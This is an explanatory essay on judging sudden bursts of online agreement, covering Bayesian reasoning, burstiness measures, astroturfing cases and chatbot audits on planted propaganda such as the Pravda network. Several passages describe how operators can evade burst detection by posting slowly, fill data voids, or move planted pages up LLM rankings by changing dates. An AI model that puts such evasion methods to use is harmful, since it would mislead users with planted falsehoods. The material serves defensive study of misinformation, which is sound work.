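Even when campaigns are much more likely to be behind false claims than true ones, unanimous agreement can still support a claim. Suppose a campaign lies behind 3% of false claims and 1% of true ones, with the same witnesses as in the table. Three unanimous witnesses then give a ratio of 24 in favour of the claim, and 20 give a ratio of 4. The ratio first drops below 1 at 38 witnesses. With fewer, the chance that they are simply right outweighs the suspicion of a campaign. The old medical claim came out differently because its truth gave nobody a reason to speak up this week, so there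 was almost no ordinary explanation to weigh against a campaign.

That example also depends entirely on the tilt. If genuine revivals of interest contribute 0.005 to each of its two probabilities, campaigns contribute the remaining 0.005 when the claim is true and 0.025 when it is false. The example therefore rests on an unstated assumption that campaigns are five times as likely to back the claim when it is false. If they were equally likely in both cases, the ratio would be 1 and the burst would not be evidence for or against the claim.

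There is some reason to expect fake crowds to back false claims more often than true ones, since people with good evidence can present it and have less need to fake support. But sponsors of true claims want to look popular too, and people generally pay for campaigns because of what they stand to gain, which may have little to do with whether the claim is true.

The fight over American net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, is a useful test because investigators found fake comments on both sides. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the regulator that repealed the rules, received more than 22 million public comments. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) summarises an investigation by the New York Attorney General, which found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband for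 America, an industry coalition, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that submitted 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repeal. It hired firms to recruit real supporters with offers such as gift cards, but the firms instead made up comments under real people's names. A 19-year-old student used software to submit 7.7 million comments supporting the rules under fake names. Investigators could not trace another 1.6 million fake comments that supported the rules.

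There were therefore about 8.5 million fake comments for repeal and 9.3 million against it. If a reader treated fake comments as evidence against whatever they implied about public opinion, she would have to become less confident that most people wanted the repeal and also less confident that most people did not, which is impossible. With so many fakes on each side, the sensible response is to ignore them and look at the remaining four million or so comments, or at a proper survey.

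The industry's motive fits the view that campaigns follow interests. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reported that internal documents described the aim as giving the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. That would have been useful to the industry whether or not the public agreed with it. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, but criticised the organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's role.

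One proceeding can't establish how often campaigns back falsehoods, and comments on a policy differ from claims about vitamins or attacks. It does show that campaigns don't favor falsehoods in every setting. An AI system would need evidence about the specific kind of claim before lowering its belief, for example that most remedies promoted in past bursts without new trials later failed. Without such evidence, discovering a campaign justifies ignoring the agreement it produced, but not counting that agreement against the claim.

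### Doubting the support and doubting the claim

Philosophers have a standard distinction for these two responses. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, described two kinds of "defeater", his term for a consideration that undoes a reason for belief. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, while an undercutting defeater is only a reason to doubt that the original reason supports the conclusion. In Pollock's example, someone sees an object that looks red, then learns that red lights are shining on it. She can no longer infer its colour from how it looks, but it might well be red.

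If an undercutter removes all the support that agreement gave a claim, the reader's odds on the claim return to what they were before the agreement appeared. A rebutter can push the odds lower than that. In the Southport case, tracing the false name to a single post would have undercut the agreement on it, while the police statement about the suspect's birthplace rebutted the claim that he had arrived by boat.

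This distinction also answers the common complaint that distrusting a claim because of who spread it means judging the claim by its origin. The complaint is fair if a reader concludes that a claim is false merely because a lobby group paid for the posts, but not if the reader just stops counting the posts as evidence. Testimony is worth something because speakers would probably have said something else if the facts had been different, and paying them to say a particular thing makes that less likely. Counting the payment as evidence against the claim is sometimes reasonable too, but only with evidence that claims promoted in this way tend to be false.

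Who is behind the posts matters much less if they contain something a reader can check. A mathematical proof is valid or invalid whoever pays for it, and a genuine public record remains good evidence when a paid account links to it. An AI system that finds such a record in a suspicious burst should assess it separately from the burst. The system may still need to consider what the campaign left out, since an organiser can mislead readers by selecting which genuine documents to share.

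Defeaters can be misleading. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes Tom Grabit, whom an acquaintance sees stealing a library book. Tom's mother says that Tom was abroad that day and that his identical twin was in the library. Her statement seems to remove the acquaintance's reason for accusing Tom, but she is a compulsive liar and there is no twin. An accusation that a protest movement is fake can mislead in the same way. It is itself a report, and people who want the movement ignored have a motive to make it. Before an AI system discards thousands of posts because of such an accusation, it should estimate how likely someone would have been to make it if the movement were real.

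### When no burst arrives

If a claim would produce agreement if it were true, a lack of agreement is evidence against it. In the explosion example, a day without any burst had a ratio of 0.05, which is 20 to 1 against an explosion. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has made the most systematic study of this kind of inference, including in the essay *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). In an Illinois Times column, he calls it the "no news shortcut" and says it works for the Eiffel Tower, since anyone who hasn't heard that the tower has collapsed can safely assume it is still standing.

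Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, set out Goldberg's conditions. The hearer must rely on a source that reliably covers the subject. The source must have had enough time to find out and report, and it must have been silent. The hearer must also have been in a position to notice a report if there had been one. Pedersen and Kallestrup argue that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong when coverage is this good. On their view, if the hearer then lacks enough evidence to justify believing a claim, that lack justifies disbelieving it.

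In December 2012, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* put an obituary of the elder George Bush online, nearly six years before he died. Every major outlet would report the death of a former American president within minutes. A reader who found the obituary, searched for other reports an hour later and found none should have concluded that the magazine had made a mistake, because the missing burst of reports was stronger evidence than the obituary.

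The inference fails when any of its conditions isn't met, and Goldberg's column is mostly about such cases. A friend of his refused to believe that extreme poverty had fallen greatly over two decades, because he thought he would have heard about it. The decline was real but had received little coverage. Suppose the friend's usual news sources had a 20% chance of covering the decline prominently if it was happening, and a 10% chance of running such a story by mistake if it wasn't. Their silence would then be 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.89, times as likely if the decline was happening as if it wasn't, so it should barely have changed his mind. Gradual changes seldom cause a burst of coverage on any particular day, and neither do conditions in a local prison, especially where the local newspaper has closed.

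Sources can also have reasons to keep quiet, as British outlets did when the law barred them from naming the Southport suspect. A reader may follow only outlets that leave out stories unwelcome to their audience, a practice the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla call "partisan coverage filtering". A language model without web search has no information about anything that happened after its developers collected its training text, so its lack of information about an event last week is no evidence that the event didn't happen. A model with search still has to allow for the time it takes reporters to write and the search engine to find their pages.

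Even without a campaign, a burst can be a warning sign if expected evidence is missing. Suppose thousands of people post that a bridge in a busy city centre has collapsed, but an hour later nobody has posted a photograph. The posts alone favour a collapse by 5 to 1. With so many people interested, a real collapse would have produced a photograph 95% of the time. If we assume that nobody would fake one, the lack of a photograph favours no collapse by 20 to 1. Together, the evidence is 4 to 1 against a collapse, so the reader should think one less likely than she did before the posts appeared. If three people had reported the collapse of a remote footbridge at night, the lack of a photograph would have meant very little, and their reports would have made a collapse more likely.

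*The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) gives a general model of this effect for scientific experiments. The more interest a true hypothesis attracts, the more successful experiments it should yield, both strong and weak. If more weak results arrive without a strong one, the hypothesis can become less probable. People sometimes become less convinced of a hypothesis after seeing weak evidence for it. This is correct reasoning under the model's conditions, although the psychologists who had already observed it explained it as a mistake. When an AI system reads a thousandth post that merely repeats the claim about a bridge, it should look harder for a photograph, an official statement or a named witness, because at least one of them ought to exist by then.

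## How bursts in time are measured and what they reveal

A burst's suddenness can be evidence only if there is a standard for how sudden is unusual. The usual baseline is a Poisson process, in which reports arrive at random but at a steady average rate. Random arrivals cluster more than most people expect. If reports come every ten minutes on average, about one gap in 20 is longer than half an hour, and about one in ten is shorter than a minute, so two reports within a minute of each other are not unusual.

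### A single number for burstiness

Burstiness is how unevenly events are spread in time compared with this baseline. The best-known measure uses only the gaps between consecutive reports:

B = (s − m) / (s + m)

Here m is the mean gap and s is the standard deviation of the gaps. Perfectly regular reports have s = 0, so B is −1. Random arrivals have s equal to m, so B is 0. B approaches 1 when very long silences separate dense clusters. *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences* (Kim and Jo, 2016) credits the formula to Goh and Barabási's *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems* (2008). A review, *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (2024), still lists it among the most accepted measures.

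Both series below contain seven reports in one hour.

| Series | Minutes between reports | m | s | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 8, 12, 10, 9, 11, 10 | 10 | 1.3 | −0.77 |
| Clumped | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 55 | 10 | 20.1 | 0.34 |

A score of 0.34 looks modest for a series that is almost as clumped as seven reports can be. Kim and Jo show that the highest possible B depends on the number of gaps, n:

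highest B = (√(n − 1) − 1) / (√(n − 1) + 1)

The highest possible B is 0.38 for six gaps and 0.82 for a hundred. A chatbot that fetches ten dated pages has nine gaps between dates, so B could never exceed 0.48, however suspicious the dates look. The corrected measure can range from −1 to 1 for any number of gaps, and is 0.87 for the clumped series.

B also has limits that no correction for length removes. It doesn't depend on the unit of time, so six reports in five days followed by 55 days of silence would also score 0.34. A more awkward problem is that B depends on when the record begins, and a burst of agreement has, by definition, few or no earlier reports. If a thousand posts appear at random times within one hour and the record begins with the first of them, B is about 0. If the record begins a month earlier, the long silence counts as a gap and the same posts score about 0.94. Anyone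 who quotes a burstiness score for a new claim therefore needs to say when the record began.

Honest people normally score above zero too. Goh and Barabási found that e-mails, phone calls, library loans and print jobs were all much burstier than random arrivals. People do things in batches, with long pauses in between.

### Finding where a burst begins and ends

B gives one score for a whole record. The computer scientist Kleinberg (2002), in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams*, wanted to locate individual bursts, originally to organise his own e-mail. His simplest detector takes a list of gaps and assumes that reports come from a source that is always in either a slow state or a fast one. It then finds the sequence of states with the lowest total cost. In a state that produces a reports per minute on average, a gap of x minutes costs

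ax − ln a

so short gaps are cheaper in the fast state and long gaps are cheaper in the slow one. Every change of state costs

ln((1 − p) / p)

where p is the assumed probability of a change between one report and the next.

Suppose the slow state produces a report every ten minutes, the fast state produces one every minute, and p is 0.05. A one-minute gap carries a penalty of 2.40 in the slow state and 1.00 in the fast state, a difference of 1.40. Each change of state adds 2.94, so entering and leaving the fast state adds 5.89. Four one-minute gaps reduce the penalty by only 5.61, too little to justify the switch, but five reduce it by 7.01. The detector would therefore mark the first six reports of the clumped series as a burst. It would also treat a burst with a five-minute lull in the middle as one burst, because staying in the fast state through the lull adds only 2.20 to the penalty.

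The method gives each burst a start, an end and a weight, which measures how much better the fast state fits the data during the burst than the normal state does. A fuller version uses a series of increasingly fast states to find short, intense bursts inside longer, milder ones. Kleinberg also adapted the method to documents that arrive in batches, by comparing the share of relevant documents in each batch with the usual share. That version suits web pages better, since many carry a date but no time. It also avoids mistaking a busy news day for a burst about one claim.

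He tested the detector on 34,344 of his own messages. Among those that mentioned "ITR", a research funding programme, one burst ended on 15 November 1999 and another on 5 January 2000, both application deadlines. Messages containing "prelim", his university's word for a mid-term exam, clustered around the exams in each of three courses. The bursts were real, and scheduled deadlines and exams were enough to produce them.

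### How close in time is suspicious?

To find accounts that act together, researchers usually look for accounts that did the same thing within the same time window. They link those accounts in a coordination network, a graph that they can divide into groups. Longer windows link more unrelated accounts by chance. Suppose 1,000 unconnected people repost a popular message at random times during one day. Of the 499,500 possible pairs, about 58 will fall in the same ten-second window, about 20,800 in the same hour, and all of them in the same day.

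*Setting the clock* (Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi, 2026) tested window lengths on 14 influence campaigns whose accounts were already labelled. The researchers linked accounts that reposted the same message within a given window, from ten seconds to one day. Precision was the share of accounts in a group of linked accounts that belonged to the campaign, and recall was the share of the campaign's accounts that appeared in any group.

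The shortest windows often produced groups with very high precision, and precision generally fell as longer windows took in ordinary users. But in some campaigns, the short windows rarely produced a group made up mostly of campaign accounts. The table shows the two extremes.

| Campaign | Groups per 10-second window | Groups per 1-hour window | Groups per 1-day window | Short windows with a campaign-majority group |
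|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt and UAE | 1.5 | 3.8 | 14 | over 80% |
| Ghana and Nigeria | 1.3 | 9.5 | 83 | over 80% |
| Armenia | 1.4 | 8.3 | 77 | near zero |
| Venezuela (first of two) | 2.5 | 34 | 196 | near zero |

Longer windows were more likely to reveal the slower campaigns, but they also included more bystanders. No single window length worked for all 14.

The precision figures by window length cover only windows that contained at least one group made up mostly of campaign accounts. They exclude windows in which the method grouped only ordinary users, so high precision here doesn't mean that false alarms (genuine bursts flagged as manufactured) would be rare. Recall tends to be higher for long windows almost by definition, since few of a campaign's accounts will repost anything in a given ten seconds.

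A fixed window can also separate two reposts made a second apart if a boundary falls between them. Overlapping the windows by 50% or 80% should keep such pairs together, but it barely changed precision or recall. Panayiotou and colleagues note that they merged each window with the next one before grouping the accounts, which may already have reunited many of the split pairs. For their method, at least, overlap increased computation with little benefit.

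A chatbot that sees only publication dates can't use any window shorter than a day. In the example of the popular message, every pair of strangers coincides within a one-day window.

### Fake trends and fake reviews

Timing is most revealing when a campaign has to be fast to succeed. Twitter's list of trending topics favored sudden popularity. In *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019) discovered a large business in Turkey that exploited this. Operators made many accounts post a chosen keyword at almost the same moment, usually among random words such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". Some of the accounts belonged to real people whose passwords the operators had obtained. The operators then deleted the posts, typically within ten minutes. Twitter's algorithm did not check for deletions, so the keyword stayed on the list after the posts were gone.

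The researchers found 19,485 keywords that 108,682 accounts promoted in this way between June 2015 and September 2019. In the summer of 2019, the attacks accounted for 47.5% of Turkey's top five trends on an average day. Most attacked keywords started trending about five minutes after the median post that mentioned them, while the median for other trends was 63 minutes.

The difference in speed is striking, but the researchers identified the attacks by their deleted posts. Their classifier looked for at least four deleted posts of random words in a 1% sample of Twitter, and checked that more than 45% of all such posts about the keyword had been deleted. Breaking news can also make a topic trend in minutes, but it doesn't lead hundreds of people to publish and delete gibberish. In the researchers' evaluation, the classifier caught 98.9% of the attacks and made no false accusations.

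A fake burst can also start a real one. In September 2018 an attack pushed a slogan meaning "Syrians get out" onto the trending list. The public noticed and mostly disapproved, and the slogan became a national controversy. Several academic studies later attributed it to ordinary users. A search the next day would have found thousands of sincere posts but none of the posts that started it. Discovering an attack would not have revealed much about who was right either, because the accounts were for hire. One cluster of them promoted 80 trends each for the main opposition party and the governing party.

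Elmas and colleagues reported the problem to Twitter in 2019 and 2020, but the attacks were still going on in February 2021. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) describes the same pattern of bulk posting, usually within a minute, followed by immediate deletion.

Product reviews arrive much more slowly, so Fei, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Exploiting Burstiness in Reviews for Review Spammer Detection*, counted them in two-week periods and found 10,251 bursts among 210,761 Amazon reviews of software. They assumed that reviewers in the same burst tend to be alike, so that good evidence against one raises suspicion of the others. They didn't treat a burst as proof of fraud, because it might follow a television advert.

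One burst consisted of seven reviews between 28 September and 10 October 2007. It included almost all of the product's good reviews, and later one-star reviews arrived at scattered times. Six of the seven reviewers had no verified purchases. Six had also reviewed other products of the same brand around the same time, sometimes with identical text.

The full method combined shared bursts with purchase records, unusual ratings, repeated wording and each reviewer's own posting pattern. It labelled 508 of the 4,465 reviewers as spammers, 794 as genuine and 3,163 as mixed. Three employees of a shopping site then checked 50 of the supposed spammers and 50 of the supposedly genuine reviewers. On average, they judged 38 of the first group and one of the second to be spammers.

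A simpler version that used only shared bursts and purchase records did much worse, with 28 out of 50 confirmed. The researchers also trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart by the wording of their burst reviews. It was right 77.6% of the time with the full method's labels and 59.6% with the simpler version's, compared with 50% for guessing. Nobody knew for certain which reviews were fake, so these figures measure agreement with human judgment and with the text. They suggest that bursts were mainly useful for deciding whom to examine. *Modeling Review Spam Using Temporal Patterns and Co-bursting Behaviors* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2016) later examined reviewers who burst together.

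### Can timing separate events from campaigns?

Many honest bursts are as sudden as any attack. An earthquake makes thousands of people post within seconds. A central bank announces its interest rate at a fixed minute. Scientific journals often send papers to reporters in advance under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, so dozens of articles about a study can appear at once after years in which nobody mentioned its finding. Those articles all draw on the same paper and press release, so they may need to count for less than independent reports, but their simultaneous appearance is not a sign of manipulation.

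The shape of a burst's rise and fall gives some information. Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, studied daily views of nearly five million YouTube videos. About 90% of the videos had little activity or activity that looked random. The other 500,000 or so had bursts, which fell into three types. The table's last column follows from the typical rate of decline they measured for each type.

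| What drove the burst | Share of all views on the peak day | Views ten days after the peak, relative to one day after |
|---|---|---|
| An outside trigger, with little sharing | over 80% | 4% |
| An outside trigger, with much sharing | 20–80% | 25% |
| Word of mouth | under 20% | 63% |

Interest that spreads by word of mouth builds before its peak and fades slowly, whereas an outside trigger causes a sudden jump. Searches for "tsunami" jumped suddenly after the disaster of December 2004, while searches for a Harry Potter film grew before its release and declined almost symmetrically afterwards.

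The distinction between outside triggers and internal dynamics is the wrong one for a reader worried about manipulation, because an operator's instruction to a thousand accounts and an earthquake are both outside triggers. A fake push that nobody takes up should jump and collapse, as should a true story that bores people. If the push catches on, as the Turkish slogan did, its decline may look like that of real news. *Response Functions to Critical Shocks in Social Sciences* also describes outside shocks and a system's internal dynamics as closely entangled most of the time. And the decline is visible only afterwards, when a chatbot may already have answered the question.

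Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Early Detection of Promoted Campaigns on Social Media*, tested how soon promotion becomes detectable. They compared 75 hashtags that advertisers paid to promote on Twitter with 852 that trended without payment. The volume of posts followed similar curves for both kinds. At the moment of trending, a system using 487 features of the posts and accounts could rank a random advertised hashtag as more likely to be promoted than a random unpaid one 75% of the time. This rose to over 95% with data from after that moment. Information about the users was more helpful early on, and timing became more useful only at the later stage. Open advertising is only a stand-in for hidden campaigns, which may be harder to detect because their organisers try to avoid notice.

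The spread of delays between an event and the posts about it looks more promising. People who react separately hear the news at different times and take different amounts of time to write, so their posts should be spread out. If fifty accounts respond to a minor news item within the same three seconds, that is hard to explain as separate reactions. But automatic news feeds and embargoed articles also have very short delays, and someone running coordinated accounts can add random delays with a line of code.

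A public trigger is easier to check. An earthquake catalogue, a court calendar or a journal's publication date can show that people had a reason to speak at that moment. But the trigger has to explain the specific claim, not only the interest in its subject. The Southport attack explains why thousands of people were discussing a suspect that evening, but not how any of them could have known his name.

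### Campaigns that post slowly

Suppose an operator gives 1,000 accounts the same claim and has each one post it at a random time over the next 30 days. A post would appear every 43 minutes on average. B would be close to 0, and a Kleinberg detector that takes its slow rate from the same record would find no major burst. Of the 499,500 pairs of accounts, only about two would post in the same ten-second window. One-day windows would catch many pairs, but they would also link anyone else who discussed the topic that day. This is a practical problem, since short windows missed the campaigns in Armenia and Venezuela, although long idle periods may partly explain that result.

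Some campaigns are less effective when they move slowly. Elmas and colleagues suggest that some of the few failed attacks on Twitter's trends may have spread their posts over too long a period. A slow campaign also can't influence what people read in the first hours after a violent attack, when they want to know who did it and the police have not named anyone. But an operator who wants to influence search results or training text loses little by waiting, because web pages stay online and training text preserves little information about when they appeared. Checking for sudden bursts is therefore a weak defence against the campaigns most likely to be aimed at AI systems.

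A fixed bonus for gradual agreement would make this worse. In the previous section's example, agreement on false claims was four times as likely to be sudden as agreement on true ones. If the rates are 40% and 10%, gradual growth multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. If operators slow down until agreement on false claims is sudden only 10% of the time, that factor falls to 1. A model still using the old rates would multiply the odds by 1.5 for every false claim that gained agreement gradually.

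## New sources and planted stories

An operator can avoid timing checks by posting slowly, but still needs sites and accounts to post from, and new ones are cheap to set up. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* reported that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, was finding another 300 to 500 "AI content farms" each month. These sites publish AI-written articles that look like the work of human journalists.

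Planted stories often come from sources with little history. Source age is how long a site, account or page has existed and how far back its publishing record goes. At least five dates are relevant to a source's age, and they can differ.

| Date | Where to find it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| When someone registered the site's domain | Public registry records | A new owner can buy an old domain |
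| When someone created the account | The profile, if the platform shows it | A new user can buy or hijack an old account |
| When the source began publishing | Saved copies in the Internet Archive | Filler articles can build up a record |
| When the page came out | The page or its hidden metadata | The publisher can enter any date |
| When the events happened | The text itself | A new article can contain old facts |

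The Miami Chronicle, one of several fake local newspapers with links to Russia, went online in February 2024 with a tagline claiming to have delivered Florida news since 1937. A domain registry lookup is enough to refute that, because the registry records when the domain was registered and the publisher can't edit the date. The same check exposed the backdated article on One Nation's site.

But a domain's registration date may be older than its current ownership. A domain that changes hands before it fully expires keeps its original date. If the registry deletes it first, the next owner gets a new date but still inherits other sites' links to the address. The Hairpin, an American women's website, closed in 2018. By early 2024 a Serbian entrepreneur had bought its domain and filled the site with AI-written articles.

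People also buy and sell existing accounts. Channel3 Now, the outlet that spread the false name after the Southport attack, had a YouTube channel with decade-old videos about rally cars in Russian. The videos led some people to suspect a Russian operation. Someone speaking for the outlet told the BBC that it had bought the channel and renamed it, so the channel's age was no evidence that the outlet had a long record.

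A publishing record takes more work to fake, but political groups have done it. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) describes how the 51 Democratic sites mixed slanted political stories with aggregated local news and short pieces about sports teams. Journalists call such outlets "pink slime". Interlochen Public Radio (2026) reports that Metric Media, one of the largest networks, created an estimated 1,200 of them. Michigan Public (2022) described conservative papers in Illinois that stop publishing and reappear at election time. By its second election, such a paper no longer looks new by any of the dates in the table, though a reader may notice the gap in its publishing record.

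### How well does site age identify disinformation?

Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, tested whether technical records could identify disinformation sites before they published anything. They trained a classifier on 33 features of each site's domain, security certificate and hosting, using about 550 disinformation sites, 550 genuine news sites and 550 sites that carried no news. Genuine news sites were much more likely to have old registrations and distant expiry dates. On these data, the classifier ranked a randomly chosen disinformation site as more suspicious than a randomly chosen other site about 95% of the time.

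Time since registration ranked only 21st of the 33 features by importance, but this probably understates how much age matters. The top feature was whether the domain name contained a word such as "herald" or "tribune". Such words mainly help to separate news-like sites from the rest of the web, which was part of the classifier's task but is irrelevant to a reader choosing between two news sites. The list also included three closely related measures of age, ranked 21st to 23rd, and importance scores of this kind tend to split credit among overlapping features.

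The classifier performed much worse outside the laboratory. Hounsel and colleagues ran it on 1.3 million websites over five days, checked 100 that it had labelled as disinformation, and found that only five were. The researchers thought this was accurate enough for human moderators, who can discard false positives quickly, and the pilot found two previously unreported disinformation sites. An AI system that automatically distrusted every flagged site would have been wrong about 95 of those 100.

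The main reason is probably that disinformation sites are rare, which would also limit a check on age alone. Suppose 80% of fake news sites are less than a year old, compared with 10% of genuine ones, and one news site in 100 is fake. Out of 10,000 news sites, 80 fake ones and 990 genuine ones would be young. Being young would multiply the odds that a site is fake by eight, but the chance would still be only about 7%.

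Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, judged sites by what they had published. A language model rated each article for accuracy, bias, propaganda and misleading headlines. The researchers then combined the ratings for each of 300 sites to predict whether Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, considered its credibility low, medium or high. They gave each article the weight

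1 / (year of the site's latest article − year of this article + 1)

so an article from the latest year counts fully and one from the year before counts half. This weighting raised accuracy from 83% to 88%.

Giving recent articles more weight should be especially useful when a site gets a new owner. Suppose a site publishes ten sound articles a year for nine years, then a new owner publishes ten misleading ones. The misleading articles make up 10% of the site's record without the weights and 34% with them.

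The weighting does very little for new sites, because the formula counts in whole years and all the articles on a site a few weeks old will usually have the same weight. The method was still right about 92% of 60 sites whose articles all appeared after the language model's release, 30 of which had not existed before then. GPT-5.5, asked to rate the same sites from what it already knew, was right about 56%. The method's accuracy on new sites should be attributed to reading the articles and checking them against search results. Most of the errors that Eldifrawi and colleagues analysed involved sites with few articles, and none involved a site with eight or more, a number that an operator who writes with AI could easily produce.

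### The preference for recent pages

Language models may prefer new pages instead of being wary of them. Fang, Tao and Chen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, took passages from a standard test collection for search engines, put an invented publication date in front of each and had seven models rank them. The models consistently moved passages with newer dates up the list. The average year of the top ten results shifted forward by up to 4.78 years, and some passages moved by as many as 95 places. When models compared two equally relevant passages, adding dates reversed their preference up to 25% of the time on average.

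The effect was smaller in larger models, but all seven showed it. These models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, are now old, so the effect in current models could be quite different. If it persists, an operator could move a planted page up the list just by changing its date.

For many questions, a page's publication date is a poor indicator of whether its information still applies, though preferring recent pages makes sense for a question about today's weather. A tax guide published this week can repeat last year's rates, and a statute from 1998 may still be in force. Zhong, Cai and colleagues (2026) make this argument about AI search at the Chinese company Baidu in *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts*. Baidu's conventional freshness score compares a page's publication time with how recent an answer the query needs. They propose also assessing whether the information fits the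 time, software version or stage of events in the question, and whether something newer has replaced it.

### Data voids

A data void is a topic with few reliable pages, so a handful of new pages can dominate search results. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in 2018. Suppose a chatbot fetches ten pages for each question. On a topic with a thousand good pages, ten planted pages would have to outrank all of them to fill the results. If only two good pages exist, eight planted ones can fill the remaining places without outranking either.

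Some voids come from breaking news. Before the rumour began, no page connected the false name with the Southport attack, so the first pages to do so had no competition. A page's age doesn't help to identify false reports in such a case, because the accurate pages about the attack were new too. The site's age helps more, since established outlets were also covering the attack.

Other voids concern details too obscure for reporters to cover, or phrases that a campaign has invented. A new page stands out more on an old, obscure topic, but there may be no better source to use instead. If an AI system discards the new pages and has nothing left, it should tell the user that it found no reliable source.

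### Tests of chatbots on planted stories

Several tests have asked chatbots about stories that propagandists planted. In June 2024, NewsGuard tested chatbots on fake local news sites created by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive living in Moscow. Genetic Literacy Project's *Check your sources* (2024) summarises that test. In March 2025, NewsGuard ran another on the Pravda network, the pro-Kremlin group of sites that may be aimed at AI training data. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Misinformation Review, responds to that audit with a separate test. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a fourth, on which the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard.

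| Test | Source of the false stories | Answers | Repeated or did not challenge them |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, June 2024 | Dougan's fake local news sites | 570 | 32% |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Pravda network | 450 | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Pravda network | 416 | 5% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 | China, Iran and Russia | 180 | 7% |

The two Pravda tests took place within a few weeks of each other, but one found more than six times the failure rate of the other, so this table is not a reliable record of progress. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its coding scheme, used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and counted as failures some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

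NewsGuard also regularly audits how often chatbots repeat false claims in the news. The headline rate rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, but over the same year the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Among the questions they did answer, the rate rose from 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase than in the headline rate.

### Was the Pravda network exploiting data voids?

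Alyukov and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 questions from Manchester and Bern, four times per chatbot in each city. Only 34 of the 416 answers linked to a Pravda site, and only four of those used the link to support a false claim. Around ten others treated the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports", which seems to give the site too much credit.

All 34 links came from narrow questions. The researchers wrote five questions to match details in Pravda stories, and these produced links in 20 of 160 answers. Five questions from NewsGuard produced links in 14 of 160. Three broad questions about widely debunked claims produced none in 96 answers. The researchers conclude that data voids explain the links better than LLM grooming does.

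The two explanations are less opposed than this conclusion suggests. A data void explains why a chatbot fetched a page, but somebody still had to write the page. An operator who can't outrank the BBC on a major story has good reason to choose obscure ones, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that people sometimes create data voids deliberately. Their result counts more heavily against the idea that planted text had changed the models' answers in general, because false answers should then have been common on widely covered claims too. But the 416 answers came from only 13 questions, so they amount to far fewer than 416 independent tests.

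Filtering sources by age would have been a weak defence. Viginum, the French agency that exposed the network in early 2024, dated the network's first sites for Western readers to June 2023. Those sites were nearly two years old by the time of these tests, so a rule against sites less than a year old would not have excluded them. A list of known Pravda domains would have worked better. Thirty answers linked to Pravda without supporting its claim, and only one of them explicitly flagged the site as a source of disinformation.

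Established state media are an even harder case for such a rule. A report by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, found state-aligned propaganda in 57% of chatbot answers about global conflicts, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). Citing an outlet isn't the same as endorsing it. But Russia's TASS traces its history to 1904, so a bonus for age would favour it over most independent newsrooms.

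### Chatbots against search engines

For the test in August 2026, NewsGuard's researchers wrote 30 questions based on false narratives from December 2025 to July 2026. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots debunked the false narratives about three quarters of the time and failed to challenge them in 12 of 180 answers (7%). The search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages (15%).

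NPR counted a results page as a failure only if its relevant links offered nothing but false information. A page with one accurate link among several false ones would pass, which if anything makes the chatbots' lead more impressive. The AI summaries did worse than the links below them, although most of the 62 still debunked the narrative. Google's summaries appeared for all but three questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of those. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the supposed failures included useful context.

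The chatbots may have done well because fact-checkers had already addressed the false narratives. Abu-Fadel also describes research by Morgan Wack and others, in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest. The models failed more than three times as often without a fact-check. Many of the narratives in NPR's test were months old, so we can't tell from the results how the same chatbots would do in the first hours of a burst.

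Checking a source's age could have made one of the mistakes worse. Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to Le Point, a French magazine founded in 1972. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine, which had never published it. A system that looked up the magazine's age would have trusted the claim more. It needed to check whether the claim appeared on Le Point's own site.

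### The fake local news sites

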